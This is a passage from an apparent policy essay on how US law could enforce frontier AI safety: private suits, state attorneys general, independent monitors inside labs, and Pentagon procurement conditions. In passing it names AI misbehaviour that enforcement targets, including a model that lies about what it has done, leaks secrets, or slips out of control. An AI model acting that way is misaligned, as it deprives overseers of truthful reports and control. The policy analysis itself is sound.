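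The drawbacks of private suits would include weak cases brought for a settlement, competitors suing each other, and demands for documents that a lab has good reason to keep secret. Private suits are also slow, as in the case of the turbines that kept running in Mississippi. For a model that may be dangerous now, it would help more to let a state attorney general ask a court for a temporary halt after Commerce has declined to order one. None of the proposals in the table is known to include this, but the bills that leave stronger state laws in place would allow a state to try it.

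In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked for government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. Only preserving state laws clearly helps against protection, because it keeps enforcers outside Washington. Binding standards would make a breach easier to prove, but a regulator who doesn't want to punish a supplier could still ignore it. Also in September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, favored "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", which would also mostly improve detection.

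### Whether the Pentagon could enforce safety itself

The Pentagon might instead strengthen safety enforcement. Commanders have good reason to dislike a model that lies about what it has done, leaks secrets or behaves unpredictably under pressure. The Pentagon also has people with security clearances who can investigate incidents that California would never hear about. Without a new law, it can make test results and incident reports a condition of payment in its next contract, and a supplier that falsified them could owe three times the government's loss.

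OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole federal government. Its blueprint for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to meeting safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate relies on evaluation methods and other groundwork that don't exist yet. That is a fair criticism of the timetable, but a regulator would need the same methods to decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

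The Pentagon's incentives are the larger problem. It buys only a small part of what the labs sell. In the invented example, even if the Pentagon were certain to cancel a contract worth $100 million a year, the loss would take three years to offset a $300 million gain. A threat like the one against Anthropic, which also frightened private customers, would be large enough to deter a lab, but the department used that threat to get safety restrictions removed. The Pentagon's own assessments would also measure different things from a regulator's. The Pentagon may consider a model faulty for refusing a dangerous request, even if a regulator would want it to refuse.

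The Pentagon's interests as a customer overlap with the public's mainly on model theft, sabotage and loss of control. The Pentagon could well catch these problems sooner than a state attorney general, and a sensible law would require it to share what it learns with a regulator who has security clearance. The interests overlap much less on the risks from models released to the public. A lab could release a model that helps criminals build a biological weapon and still meet every term of its military contract.
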